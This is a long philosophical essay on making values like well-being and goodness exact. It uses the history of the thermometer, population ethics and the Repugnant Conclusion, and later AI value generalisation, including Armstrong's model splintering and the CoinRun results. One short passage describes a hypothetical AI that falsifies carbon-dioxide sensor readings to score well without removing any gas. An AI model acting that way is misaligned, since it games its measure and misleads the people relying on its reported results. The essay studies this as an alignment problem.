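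The psychologist Joel Michell has a more basic doubt. Temperature turned out to have distances between its levels as well as an order, but that does not show that everything with degrees does. If happiness has only an order, a better questionnaire will not help, because there are no distances between levels of happiness to measure. Wodak's suggestion that people report their happiness logarithmically is different because, as Larroulet Philippi points out, a report can be the logarithm of someone's happiness only if that happiness already has a size.

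Arguments like Michell's are old. In the nineteenth century, the German physiologist Johannes von Kries wrote that it was "simply unfathomable" what it could mean for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. He thought that increases in a sensation differ in kind, and that asking whether two increases are equal is like asking what length equals a second. The French mathematician Jules Tannery gave the example of an object that grows hotter in the hand until the feeling of heat becomes pain. Medieval followers of Aristotle had argued similarly about heat itself. They said that heat, unlike length, does not increase when two warm bodies are put together, and concluded that each degree of heat was a different quality.

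The Aristotelians were right that temperatures do not add up in this way, but wrong to think that this ruled out measuring them. Their mistake shows that what people can conceive doesn't settle what can be measured. It doesn't show that von Kries was also mistaken, since heat was only one of many things people have thought could not be measured.

Larroulet Philippi concludes that the optimists have no good reason to give up, because Michell's argument relies on a description of the thing to be measured that they do not accept and do not have to. But they do have to say what they think happiness or depression is, in a way that allows it to be a quantity, and then show that it is one, which seems fair. Until someone does, the history of thermometry is a reason to keep trying, but not to treat today's numbers as if someone had already succeeded.

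### Judgements of value in the measure itself

Carnap's first step in explication is to make clear which everyday use of a word is meant. This is uncontroversial for "warm", but for "well-being" it already requires taking sides. One person may mean pleasure and freedom from pain, another may mean satisfaction with life as a whole, and a third may mean things like health, friendship and knowledge, whether or not they bring satisfaction.

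The philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls statements such as "unemployment lowers well-being" mixed claims. They are empirical, because researchers have to find out whether they are true, but at least one of their terms depends on a judgement about what is good for people. She does not think this makes a science of well-being impossible. She advises researchers to state these judgements openly and discuss them with the people whose lives they study, so that nobody mistakes a moral choice for a technical one.

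Choosing steam rather than melting butter as a fixed point took judgement too, but not about what makes a life go well. People who disagreed about the good life could still check that butter softened over a range of temperatures, but no similar check could settle whether a contented man whose friends have cheated him has high well-being. If his life scores 9 on one scale and 4 on another, both scales may be accurate measures of different things.

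The disagreement over John's life shows how such judgements get into the data. Plant says that people can have different reasons for feeling as they do without harming a measure of feelings. This is true of a question about how happy someone feels. But to answer a question about life satisfaction, people have to judge their lives, and two people with the same feelings and circumstances can answer differently because they hold their lives to different standards. Even if the steps on the scale were equal, the average of their answers would reflect those standards as well as their lives.

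Researchers could separate pleasure, satisfaction and health and measure each, as physicists did with heat and temperature before finding laws that connected the two. But a government choosing between a pain clinic and a job programme would also need to know how much pain relief is worth a given rise in satisfaction, and it could not learn that by measuring both more accurately.

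## When an exact moral theory contradicts intuition

Ten people have lives that score 50 each, on a scale where a life at 0 is neither better nor worse for the person than not existing. An eleventh person could come into existence with a life that scores 10, without affecting anyone else's life. Whether this would make the world better is a question in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Exact theories give conflicting answers, even if we set aside doubts about whether lives can be scored this way.

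The total view adds up everyone's score, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. A critical-level view, as Thornley defines it, subtracts a fixed amount from each score before adding them up. With a critical level of 20, the three theories give these values:

| | Total view | Average view | Critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten lives at 50 | 500 | 50 | 300 |
| Ten lives at 50 and one at 10 | 510 | 46.4 | 290 |
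| Ten lives at 50 and one at 30 | 530 | 48.2 | 310 |

Adding a life at 10 makes the world better on the total view and worse on the other two. But once the eleventh person exists, raising their score from 10 to 30 is an improvement on all three views. If n people have a total score of T, the total view ranks outcomes by T, the average view by T/n, and the critical-level view by T − 20n. When n is fixed, T/n and T − 20n rise whenever T rises, so all three views rank the outcomes in the same order.

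When n changes, these theories disagree about which outcome is better, which is more serious than the difference in the size of the degrees on mercury and alcohol thermometers. Part of the disagreement is about where to put zero, since the critical-level view is the total view with its zero moved up to 20. Moving zero doesn't affect a hospital's choice between treatments for its existing patients, because every option's score changes by the same amount, but it can affect a government's decision about whether to encourage larger families.

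### The repugnant conclusion

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a consequence of the total view that he found very hard to accept, and he called it the Repugnant Conclusion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) formulates it, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion lives with a welfare of 80 each add up to 800 billion, but 900 billion lives with a welfare of 1 each add up to 900 billion.

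Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid it. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, reaches the same conclusion without assuming that view, by comparing three worlds:

| World | People | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

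A+ seems better than A, because everyone in A gains and the extra people have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, because the same people have more total well-being and share it equally. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then by transitivity Z should be better than A.

Anyone who thinks A is better than Z has to reject one of these steps, and rejecting any of them has consequences that are hard to accept. People who hold the average view reject the first. If we start with the ten lives at 50, adding two lives at 10 lowers the average to 43.3, but adding one life at −1 lowers it only to 45.4. On the average view, it is therefore better to create one person whose life is worse than nothing than to create two people whose lives are worth living.

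The critical-level view also conflicts with the first step. With a critical level of 20, a million tormented people at −100 count as −120 million, and seven million people at 1 count as −133 million. So the population whose lives are all worth living ranks as worse. Parfit (2016) discusses a milder version, in which lives between zero and the critical level have no value either way. But on that version, it would be no worse if people in this range had lives barely worth living instead of reasonably good ones.

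Rejecting transitivity is no easier. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and would end up with A again but less money.

Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, cite formal proofs that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion requires giving up some other plausible principle. Any exact theory must therefore contradict at least one intuition, as with the size of infinite sets. A critic can't dismiss the total view merely because it contradicts one, but the proofs don't show which intuition is mistaken.

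In *Revisionary Intuitionism* (2008), Huemer favours abstract, formal intuitions, such as transitivity, over reactions to particular cases. This is reasonable if particular cases provoke more bias. However, people may find the abstract principles obvious because they are thinking of small, familiar cases. Applying the principles to worlds of any size is then like Chang's leapfrogging, because nobody has tested them on large ones.

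### Whether large numbers mislead us

John Broome gives a more direct reason to distrust the intuition. *Intuitions about large number cases* (Pummer 2013) quotes him as saying that even the best philosophers cannot intuitively grasp tens of billions of people. Broome compares this with building bridges. People with long experience of wood could judge a log by eye, but they needed engineering theory to cross wide rivers with steel and concrete. The comparison is a little generous to moral theory, because engineers can test steel before they use it and can see when a bridge design has failed.

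Huemer describes four ways intuition might go wrong about worlds A and Z. We may ask which world we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live in each. We may be unable to feel the difference between a million people and a billion. We may picture a life that is barely worth living as one that is slightly bad. And we tend to underestimate what small amounts add up to. A sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick would be about 18 million miles thick if it could be folded in half fifty times, but Huemer expects most people to guess less than a hundred feet.

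The best-known evidence that people are insensitive to large numbers comes from a survey about birds. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired economists to study whether surveys could put a price on environmental damage. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to prevent the deaths of 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Exxon stood to benefit from evidence against such surveys, but Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, later wrote that the company had not influenced the choice of studies.

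Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, blames results like this on poor survey design. For example, if a survey offers to protect a habitat with five endangered species but says that only two will benefit, people may reasonably assume they are paying to protect all five. Carson cites more than thirty tests that used separate groups, and argues that a well-designed survey can usually avoid the problem.

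Later results are mixed. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes. The average was 1,869 kroner for a very large spill and 1,086 for a small one, but no other two sizes differed by a statistically clear amount.

These surveys suggest that our reactions barely change once numbers are large. If so, we would probably feel that Z was worse than A whether or not its size made it better, which would make that feeling poor evidence about whether size matters. The surveys don't show that anyone thinks 200,000 dead birds are no worse than 2,000, because each person in the bird survey saw only one of the numbers. Parfit's readers, however, compare two populations side by side.

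This weakens the intuition without explaining it away. Once the mercury in a thermometer has reached the top of the tube, the reading is the same for every hotter bath, so it doesn't show that two baths are equally hot, or how much hotter one of them is. *Why we should distrust the repugnant intuition* argues that we imagine very large quantities inexactly, but inexactness alone could distort a judgement in either direction. The surveys suggest that people err by giving numbers too little weight, but they don't show that adding up scores gives numbers the right weight.

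Many people believe that no number of mild hangnail pains, each lasting a minute and felt by a different person, would be worse than two years of excruciating torture for one person. Pummer thinks this intuition survives, though he grants that nobody can imagine billions of years of hangnail pain. People can imagine 4, 8 or 128 years of it, and he argues that if some larger amount would change their minds, their confidence should fall as the amount rises. For many people it does not, so he infers that they would still have the intuition if they could imagine any amount. He adds that he is not calling those who disagree "broken normative thermometers".

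His test may not use long enough durations to show this. Suppose it would take a billion years of hangnail pain to outweigh the torture. A person's confidence might not have changed noticeably by 128 years, which is only about one eight-millionth of that. The test looks better if people judge durations by the number of doublings, because going from 4 years to 128 takes 5 of the about 28 doublings needed to reach a billion.

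One could also extrapolate in the opposite direction. Ten thousand hangnail pains might seem worse than one second of torture. If the same ratio held for longer periods, about 630 billion hangnail pains would be worse than two years of torture. Pummer replies that many people lose confidence in the ratio once the seconds become minutes or hours. Their doubt may be reasonable rather than biased, because an hour of continuous agony may be worse than 3,600 separate seconds of it.

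*Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality* (Vinding, 2022) contrasts the neglect of numbers with the neglect of intensity. If people also fail to grasp how bad extreme suffering is, correcting that mistake would strengthen the intuition about torture. *Against Large Number Scepticism* (Mogensen, 2022) considers the survey evidence and rejects both Broome's and Huemer's arguments.

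Huemer also argues that if one death were worse than any number of mild headaches, it would be worse than any amount of inconvenience, and governments should cut speed limits drastically to save a few lives, which hardly anyone supports. But most drivers accept a small risk to themselves so that their own journeys are shorter. Leaving someone to die in order to cure other people's headaches puts the whole loss on one person, so someone can consistently accept today's speed limits and still choose to save the life.

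Locke's example of the two hands gave evidence against touch without relying on a thermometer, and one of Huemer's examples is similar. Jon and Mary ask a friend whether they should have a third child, who would have a good life but make the family slightly worse off overall. The friend says it would be better not to. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better if their third child, Sally, had never been born. Both remarks make the same comparison, but only the first sounds reasonable.

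Huemer takes this as a sign of bias towards people who already exist. Part of the difference may be that the second remark is cruel, which doesn't make it false. If people still judge the two remarks differently when Sally is not there to hear them, their intuitions about creating people depend on when someone asks. That would be good evidence that at least one of the judgements is unreliable, but it wouldn't show which, as with the two hands.

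### Whether the theory changes the subject

P. F. Strawson complained in 1963 that explication changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many purposes, but that when it is too crude for one of them, we can make a better tool.

Strawson's defenders can accept this and still think he has a point. Suppose one visitor finds a room warm, another finds it cool, and someone is puzzled because it seems the room can't be both. Telling that person the room is at 18°C doesn't solve the puzzle. They need to know how the word "warm" depends on the person using it, which is a fact about the old concept. The new concept, temperature, helps only if someone explains how it relates to the old one.

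Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, replies that the right method depends on the goal. If philosophers want to describe the concepts people already have, they should compare their intuitions with studies of how people use words. If they want better concepts, they should follow science, which has a much better record than consulting intuitions. Justus reads Carnap as holding generally that an exact concept should take precedence over an everyday one if the exact concept is precise and fruitful enough.

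One of his examples is the stability of an ecosystem, for which ecologists have two exact concepts. A system is stable in the first sense if it stays close to its equilibrium after a small disturbance. It is more stable in the second sense the less the combined mass of its species varies over time, relative to its average. Ecologists can keep both concepts because the first suits mathematical models and the second suits fieldwork. "Better" is harder to split this way, because someone choosing between two policies can carry out only one.

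Justus appeals to the scientific record of concepts that proved useful in successful theories. That record doesn't show that an exact concept of goodness would be as useful, and an exact theory of value might still leave out what people wanted to know.

Huemer's argument raises this problem because his principles cover only whether one world is better than another "with respect to utility". He sets aside justice, freedom, knowledge and virtue by assuming that the worlds do not differ in those ways. This makes the principles easier to accept but limits what follows from them. A critic could agree that Z is better with respect to utility and still think that A is better overall.

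Parfit suggested that A might have one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music, that Z lacks, and that losing it might make the world worse even if people gained a great deal in other ways. Huemer objects that Haydn's music is only slightly inferior to Mozart's, other composers' music is only slightly inferior to Haydn's, and so on, with no obvious place for such a large gap in value. This is a serious problem for Parfit's proposal, but not for the general idea that "better" covers more than utility.

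The philosophers Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson had a more basic objection. They held that things are good only in particular ways, such as being a good pen or good for a person, and that nothing is simply good. If they are right, the total view never had an everyday concept of a good world to make exact. Huemer assumes they are wrong and says he clearly understands the question of which world is better. But people also thought they understood what it meant for two distant events to happen at the same time for everyone, until relativity gave them reason to doubt it.

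### Agreement in ordinary cases and divergence at the extremes

Two measures can agree closely in ordinary cases and still disagree about the most extreme ones. Suppose arm strength and grip strength both follow a bell curve among a million people, with a correlation of 0.9. The person with the strongest arms would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average in arm strength but typically only about 4.4 in grip strength, and around six people would have a stronger grip. The word "strong" is useful for comparing an athlete with an invalid, but it is too imprecise to determine whether the person with the strongest arms or the one with the strongest grip is stronger overall.

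Different measures of happiness also rank countries differently. Scandinavian countries tend to come top when people rate their lives as a whole, and Latin American countries tend to come top when people report how much positive emotion they feel. Someone who learned the word "happy" from clear examples, such as a contented family who are happy and a prisoner in constant pain who is not, would not have learned which of these measures the word stands for.

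People also learn "good" from cases in which most measures agree. Feeding a hungry child raises total well-being, average well-being and the well-being of someone who is badly off. In extreme cases, theories based on these measures differ far more than the two kinds of strength do. On the total view, a large enough population of barely worthwhile lives is better than ten billion excellent ones, and on the average view, one person with a well-being of 100 is better than a billion people at 99. Our ordinary judgements support both theories about equally, so they are poor evidence for what either theory implies about these cases.

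An exact theory can also leave out something that ordinary practice provided without anyone noticing. Scott Alexander gives an example in *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*. Doctors once fed patients with damaged digestive systems by putting a nutritional fluid into their veins. Many developed an unusual kind of diabetes and died. The fluid contained no chromium, which nobody had known was important because every normal diet includes enough. Alexander adds that patients on today's improved fluids still tend to be less healthy than people who eat ordinary food.

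This is a good reason to be cautious about replacing familiar values with a formula. But the doctors found the missing ingredient because their patients became ill, and people can recognise illness whatever their theory of nutrition. If a theory of value left something out, its defenders might not notice, because they would judge the results by the theory itself.

Richard Ngo thinks the search for a complete theory may never succeed. In *Arguments for moral indefinability*, he uses "moral indefinability" to mean that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and non-arbitrary as we want. One of his reasons is that moral intuitions evolved to help people coordinate in small groups, under pressures that sometimes conflicted, so they may not fit together in very different situations. Another is that many ethical concepts have no sharp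 boundaries. For instance, it is unclear whether a virus or an embryo counts as "alive".

Ngo suggests that we may have to accept a theory that is incomplete, vague or somewhat arbitrary about where its principles apply. A simple incomplete theory would rank one outcome above another only when the total, average and critical-level views agree. It would count raising the eleventh person from 10 to 30 as an improvement, but would not settle whether that person should exist.

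This theory also avoids Huemer's argument without giving up transitivity. Like the argument, it ranks Z above A+, but it does not rank A+ against A, because A+ has a higher total and a lower average. Its drawback is that A+ does not count as better than A, even though everyone in A would gain and the new people would have lives worth living.

The formal proofs show that some intuitions conflict, which makes Ngo's case stronger than a general complaint that ethics is difficult. They leave open whether we could reasonably give up one of those intuitions. Ngo thinks that depends partly on whether moral claims are more like facts or more like tastes. If they are more like tastes, we shouldn't expect a simple theory to capture them exactly, just as nobody expects one to specify exactly which foods a person enjoys. If they are more like facts, there may be a correct answer that we have not found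 yet.

### Reflective equilibrium

The philosopher John Rawls called his method of revising principles and judgements together "reflective equilibrium". We start with fairly confident judgements about cases, leaving out those we made while upset or when we stood to gain. Then we look for principles that explain these judgements. When a principle and a judgement conflict, we consider the alternatives and give up whichever seems less credible. We repeat this until our principles and judgements fit together.

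Someone might start, for example, by believing that it is good to create happy people and that A is better than Z. The first belief leads her to the total view, which conflicts with the second. She then tries the average view, but rejects it because it implies that creating an unhappy person is sometimes better than creating two happy ones. She may then accept that Z is better, give up one of Huemer's principles or settle for an incomplete theory. According to Ngo, she may also have to revise her ideas about what a moral theory should be like, such as the idea that it should answer every question.

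Huemer suggests five tests for deciding which intuition to give up. It counts against an intuition if it conflicts with firm intuitions that many people share, if several independent arguments oppose it, or if a plausible account of bias explains why people have it. It also counts against an intuition if nothing else supports or explains it, or if the opposite view has a natural theoretical explanation. He thinks the belief that A is better than Z does badly on all five.

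Reflective equilibrium resembles Chang's epistemic iteration, because both start from an imperfect standard and correct it without a secure foundation. They differ mainly in where the corrections come from. When mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, physicists could make an air thermometer, whose reading did not depend on what they hoped to find. In reflective equilibrium, each correction relies on another judgement about value. Facts can still matter, since a study might show that some factor influences people's judgements, but someone has to judge that the factor is irrelevant.

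There is also less reason to expect everyone to reach the same result in ethics. Callendar's corrections converged on almost the same temperature from different starting estimates. Nothing similar guarantees that someone who trusts Huemer's principles will end up agreeing with someone who trusts Pummer's intuition, because each could reach a different but consistent set of beliefs.

In an imaginary dialogue by Alexander, Sophisticus says that the desire to make wrongdoers suffer is just a leftover from a rule of thumb that once helped communities deter crime. Simplicio replies that Sophisticus's love of wild landscapes is also a leftover, from an instinct for finding food and water. Sophisticus then appeals to reflective equilibrium, saying that his wish for others to be happy outweighs his desire for punishment. But Alexander points out that the wish to help others could also have evolved,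 because it earned people allies. So explaining an intuition's origin is not enough to discredit it if the same kind of explanation applies to the values behind the theory.

### Whether "good" refers as "heat" does

Kripke noted that people identify heat by how it feels, but the word refers to something in the fire. If "good" also refers to a real property that our intuitions detect imperfectly, a theory of that property could correct those intuitions. The American philosopher Richard Boyd defended such a view in 1988. He held that a word refers to a property if the property regulates how people use the word in a way that tends to make what they say with it more accurate over time.

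Boyd thought "good" refers to a group of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, physical health and control over one's own life. These things tend to support one another, so they form a natural cluster. In his view, people began with moral beliefs that were roughly true of this cluster and can improve those beliefs through experience, much as scientists improve theories.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected to this with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. It adapts Hilary Putnam's example of a distant planet that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers, which the inhabitants call "water", has a different chemical structure from water. Most philosophers agree that a visitor from Earth who says "that isn't water" does not contradict the inhabitants, because their word refers to something else.

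The inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth use "good" and "right" to decide what to do and to praise and blame each other, as we do. But their use of these words responds to whether people follow certain duties, while ours is assumed to respond to the consequences of actions. On Boyd's theory, the two groups mean different things, so when we call an action right and they call it wrong, we don't contradict each other. Horgan and Timmons thought this was plainly mistaken, because the two groups really disagree about what is right. If so, "good" and "right" do not get their reference the way "water" and "heat" do.

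Boyd's defenders can reply that people can disagree about what to do even if their words refer to different properties. They can add that the objection relies on an intuition about a very unusual case, which is the kind of evidence in dispute. Rival theories of moral language may have trouble with the example as well. The objection therefore doesn't refute Boyd, but it shows that we can't just assume that "good" works like "heat".

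Even if Boyd is right, his theory might not settle population ethics. People learned to use "good" in situations where satisfying needs usually raised both total and average well-being. The property that regulated their use of the word could be either of these, or neither. Nobody has ever used the word in response to an actual population of 900 billion barely worthwhile lives. Using the theory to settle the question could also be circular, because someone who doubts that total well-being makes a world good will also doubt that "good" refers to it.

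### Applying the six checks

The total view can be tried against the same six checks as the thermometer:

| Check | Result for the total view |
|---|---|
| Agrees with intuition in clear cases | Met when the same people exist and nobody loses |
| Instruments of one type agree | Disputed; the result depends on where each person puts zero |
| Independent methods agree | Failed so far |
| Appears in laws that predict new things | Failed |
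| Conflicts with intuition have an explanation | Disputed |
| Suits the purpose | Disputed; better for some choices than others |

The first check is easy to pass, and the average and critical-level views pass it too. Under all three theories, curing someone's illness without leaving anyone else worse off makes the world better, so the check gives no reason to choose between them.

Two people who accept the total view will get the same totals from the same scores, but they may disagree about how good a life has to be to score zero. In Huemer's example, moving zero up by just over two points on his scale makes A better than Z, because it lowers the score of each of A's million people and each of Z's 100 million by that amount. Huemer says someone could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. He uses this to cast doubt on the intuition that A is better, but an error of that size would also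 make it hard to apply the total view to real populations.

The third check fails partly because the total, average and critical-level views give conflicting answers. A supporter of the total view would call the other two bad theories, as Wedgwood's clay was a bad thermometer. But platinum, air and thermocouples gave similar readings even though they relied on different physical processes. Huemer's four lines of argument for the Repugnant Conclusion may support one another, but they all depend on intuitions about value. If those intuitions share a bias, the arguments could agree for the same reason that Gmelin's thermometers did.

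For the fourth check, Huemer can point out that the total view gives a simple explanation of why Z is better than A, and simplicity is a reason in its favour, as it was for William Thomson's choice of scale. But Thomson also confirmed his brother's prediction about the melting point of ice, and the total view has made no comparable prediction that people could confirm without relying on their moral judgements.

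The evidence about large numbers is the best support for the fifth check. It explains why people might undervalue a huge population, and it correctly predicts that they will give too little weight to numbers in other cases. But it does not explain every conflict, because someone who understood the numbers perfectly could still believe that we should save one person's life rather than cure a great many headaches.

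The total view suits some decisions better than others. A health service choosing between two vaccines for the same population, with similar risks for everyone, could reasonably choose the one that does more good in total. If it had to choose between saving one patient and relieving mild pain in millions, it would also need to decide whether a large loss to one person matters more than the same total loss spread over many. A government considering a policy that would greatly increase the population would need to know whether creating people with good lives is a benefit at all, which the total view assumes.

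## Extending human values in artificial intelligence

People can often leave hard questions about a word like "harm" or "flourishing" unsettled, because the cases that raise them are rare or imaginary. AI developers have less freedom to do this, since a system trained on familiar cases then has to act in unfamiliar ones. Stuart Armstrong's *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026) gives the example of an AI told to prevent human suffering. Nobody can define "human" or "suffering" for every possible future, but the instruction still means something, because people know what it requires in ordinary situations and have some idea of how to extend it. It is much less clear what it requires for a computer copy of someone's mind, or for a mixture of a human mind and a language model.

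An AI that pursues a goal very effectively may also make unusual cases more common, whereas Gmelin's thermometer failed in extreme cold that it did not cause. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI meant to reduce atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors. If it finds a way to falsify the readings, it can score well without removing any carbon dioxide.

An AI could also create situations that people have never had to judge. Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute chat with someone they disagree with, and most object to brainwashing. Armstrong (2017) points out in *New circumstances, new values?* that an AI might be able to brainwash someone in such a chat. We can't infer much about this case from people's approval of ordinary chats, because they have always assumed that a short chat can't brainwash anyone.

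### Smiling faces labelled "happy"

Armstrong calls this kind of problem "model splintering". Features that used to occur together, such as a stopped heart and death, no longer always do, and it becomes unclear how to apply a concept that relied on the connection.

His standard example is an image classifier. Its developers train it on photographs of smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "SAD". These photographs perfectly fit both the goal of recognising emotions and the goal of reading text. Then the classifier receives a photograph of an unsmiling person marked "HAPPY". An ordinary classifier would probably go by the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That is a mistake if the developers wanted it to recognise emotions, but correct if they wanted it to read text.

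Armstrong proposed that the system should work out both goals and then ask a person which one was meant. The answer would apply to every such photograph. In 2022 his company, Aligned AI, published a test of the first step in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. An algorithm receives labelled photographs in which word and expression always match, and unlabelled ones in which they sometimes clash. It has to produce one classifier for words and another for expressions. When a tenth of the unlabelled photographs contained a clash, the company's method scored 92.5 per cent, on a measure where mostly random behaviour can score 75 per cent.

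The test was easier than the problem it stood for, because the designers had decided in advance that there were two features to find. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong explains why this matters. Suppose every training image shows either a zero above another zero or a one above another one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could also use any curve of either digit. The top and bottom digits become the important features only if later images mix them, for example by placing a zero above a one. If later images instead joined the left half of one digit to the right half of another, different features would matter. So the system can't list the possible meanings of its goal from the training data alone. It also needs information about which features vary independently in the world.

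Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the idea to a simple video game. The player runs and jumps past monsters and lava to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave no further rewards. Their algorithm produced both goals as candidates, and a person looked at one picture for each and chose the coin. They compared four players on 50,000 new levels:

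| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidate goals | 65.4% |
| Pursues the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

The player trained in the ordinary way mostly picked up the coin by accident, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. The new method clearly helped, although it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. The algorithm was proprietary, so it was hard for others to judge whether it would find the right candidates in a messier problem.

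### Finding candidates and choosing between them

Armstrong told AXRP that asking a person was only a stopgap. He thought it was harder to get the right extension onto the list than to choose it from the list. If an AI is deciding between making videos of happy people and making actual people happy, he said, most of the problem is already solved.

This is convincing when people know what they meant and the system does not, but less so for population ethics, where philosophers have long had the total and average views to choose from and still can't agree. Armstrong himself has drawn a similar distinction between preferences that people haven't expressed in enough detail, where the system needs more information from them, and preferences that are themselves unsettled, where asking again won't help.

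For such cases he suggested mixing the candidates cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms. A logarithm rises slowly when a score is already high and falls steeply as the score approaches zero, so the mixture avoids outcomes that are terrible by even one candidate's standard. He said few people could say how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most of their answers would not lead to a world without art or a world without people.

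A mixture is still an exact theory with consequences of its own. Suppose an AI gives equal weight to the total and average views. For n people who each have a well-being of a, the total is na and the average is a, so the mixture ranks outcomes by

$$\ln(na) + \ln(a) = \ln(na^2).$$

Ten billion people at 80 then count as better than 900 billion at 1, the opposite of what the total view implies, but worse than 65 trillion at 1. The mixture therefore still leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, but for populations above 64 trillion instead of 800 billion. It is also undefined when the average is below zero, just as Thomson's logarithmic scale is undefined for negative temperatures. Armstrong called the method a placeholder and accepted that it fails when candidates directly oppose each other, as when one of them treats suffering as good.

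### How language models extend a preference

In 2025 researchers tested whether nine widely used language models, which have read a great deal about human values, would find the right extension without special help. The design was much like that of the experiment with labelled faces. Each model saw a series of choices by a user in which a moral value always went together with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer a formally worded option that avoided harm to an informally worded one that promoted justice. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the pairing was reversed, so that the option avoiding harm was worded informally and the one promoting justice was worded formally.

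On average, the models followed the moral value 30 per cent of the time, and none reached the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Larger models were not reliably better. Explicitly telling the models to follow the underlying value helped somewhat, but they still scored below chance.

The first result shows which extension the models favoured when the evidence fitted both. They were not necessarily wrong about the user, since someone who makes these choices could care mainly about formal language. The result with explicit instructions is more worrying because the models had been told which kind of extension to use. However, the experiment tested how models predict a user's choices from a few examples, and a model might do worse at this than at judging an unfamiliar moral case directly.

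In 2026, Armstrong tried a less formal test on a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He based it on the story that Plato defined man as a featherless biped and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, a scientist defines humans by their upright posture and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says that this one is not a real human because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was human and that nobody should exclude a person for such reasons. It mentioned Plato and Diogenes but did not suggest that the fellow might be a chicken.

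Armstrong argued that the description of a case often decides the verdict before any moral reasoning begins. He thinks language models are good at weighing values once they have a description, but poor at noticing when it leaves out something important. One deliberately misleading question is weak evidence for this. "Fellow" usually means a person, and many human readers would probably have given the same answer.

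### Why physics may be a misleading guide

Armstrong used temperature to explain that a concept can have more than one successor. He said on the AXRP podcast that remarks like "it feels hot today" led directly to both the physicist's definition of temperature, based on how energy changes with entropy, and the science of how people feel heat and cold.

He added that physics "might lead us a bit astray", because its concepts usually seem to have a single clear extension. He suspected that this might partly be an illusion, if physicists had discarded other possibilities. The history of temperature supports this suspicion. Thomson defined two absolute scales and dropped one, and physicists still disagree about the temperature of a moving body.

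His formal account of changing models also starts from physics. A model in his sense has a set of features, a range of situations where it is supposed to hold, and probabilities that connect some features with others. The ideal gas law is a simple example. For n moles of gas at pressure P, volume V and temperature T,

$$PV = nRT,$$

where R is a constant. One mole in a one-litre cylinder at 0°C should have a pressure of 22.7 bar, whatever the gas is. A more detailed law, due to van der Waals, adds two constants, a and b, that differ from gas to gas:

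$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT.$$

It gives about 22.3 bar for nitrogen and 20.1 bar for carbon dioxide. The old model treats a mole of gas in that cylinder as a single situation, while the new one divides it into several. To compare the models, Armstrong translates the detailed model's predictions into the simple model's terms. The new model adds detail whether or not the predictions match, but a mismatch also exposes an error in the old one. A model of bouncing atoms can reproduce the ideal gas law as a statistical average, but different kinds of atoms may depart from it in different ways.

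A goal can split into two in the same way. Suppose someone is told to put the same amount of gas into every cylinder. Under the ideal gas law, filling each one to the same pressure also puts the same number of molecules in each. But if one cylinder holds nitrogen and another holds carbon dioxide, equal pressures no longer mean equal numbers of molecules. Better physics reveals this difference but does not determine which to aim for. Someone worried about the cylinders bursting would want equal pressures, while a chemist planning a reaction would want equal numbers of molecules.

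Armstrong's slides, *“Generalised” models*, set a sequence of moral outlooks alongside the sequence of physical ones. Moralities based on honour, guilt, law, religion and utility reach many of the same conclusions, but from concepts that are hard to compare. Physicists could test a translation between their theories with a pressure gauge, but no such test exists for translating honour into utility. An AI that only predicts events can drop the concept of a human being if it finds a better way to predict them, but one that is supposed to protect people has to keep that concept or a replacement for it.

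Armstrong does not think this makes extension hopeless. He cites the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, a result its writers did not intend. This is a good example of a value growing beyond its first application, but we call it a success partly because we hold the later value. He also notes that human rights were fairly easy to extend because no other humanlike species, such as the Neanderthals, survives to blur the boundary. An AI might help create beings that blur it.

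### What people would want if they knew more

An earlier proposal was to extrapolate people instead of their concepts. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

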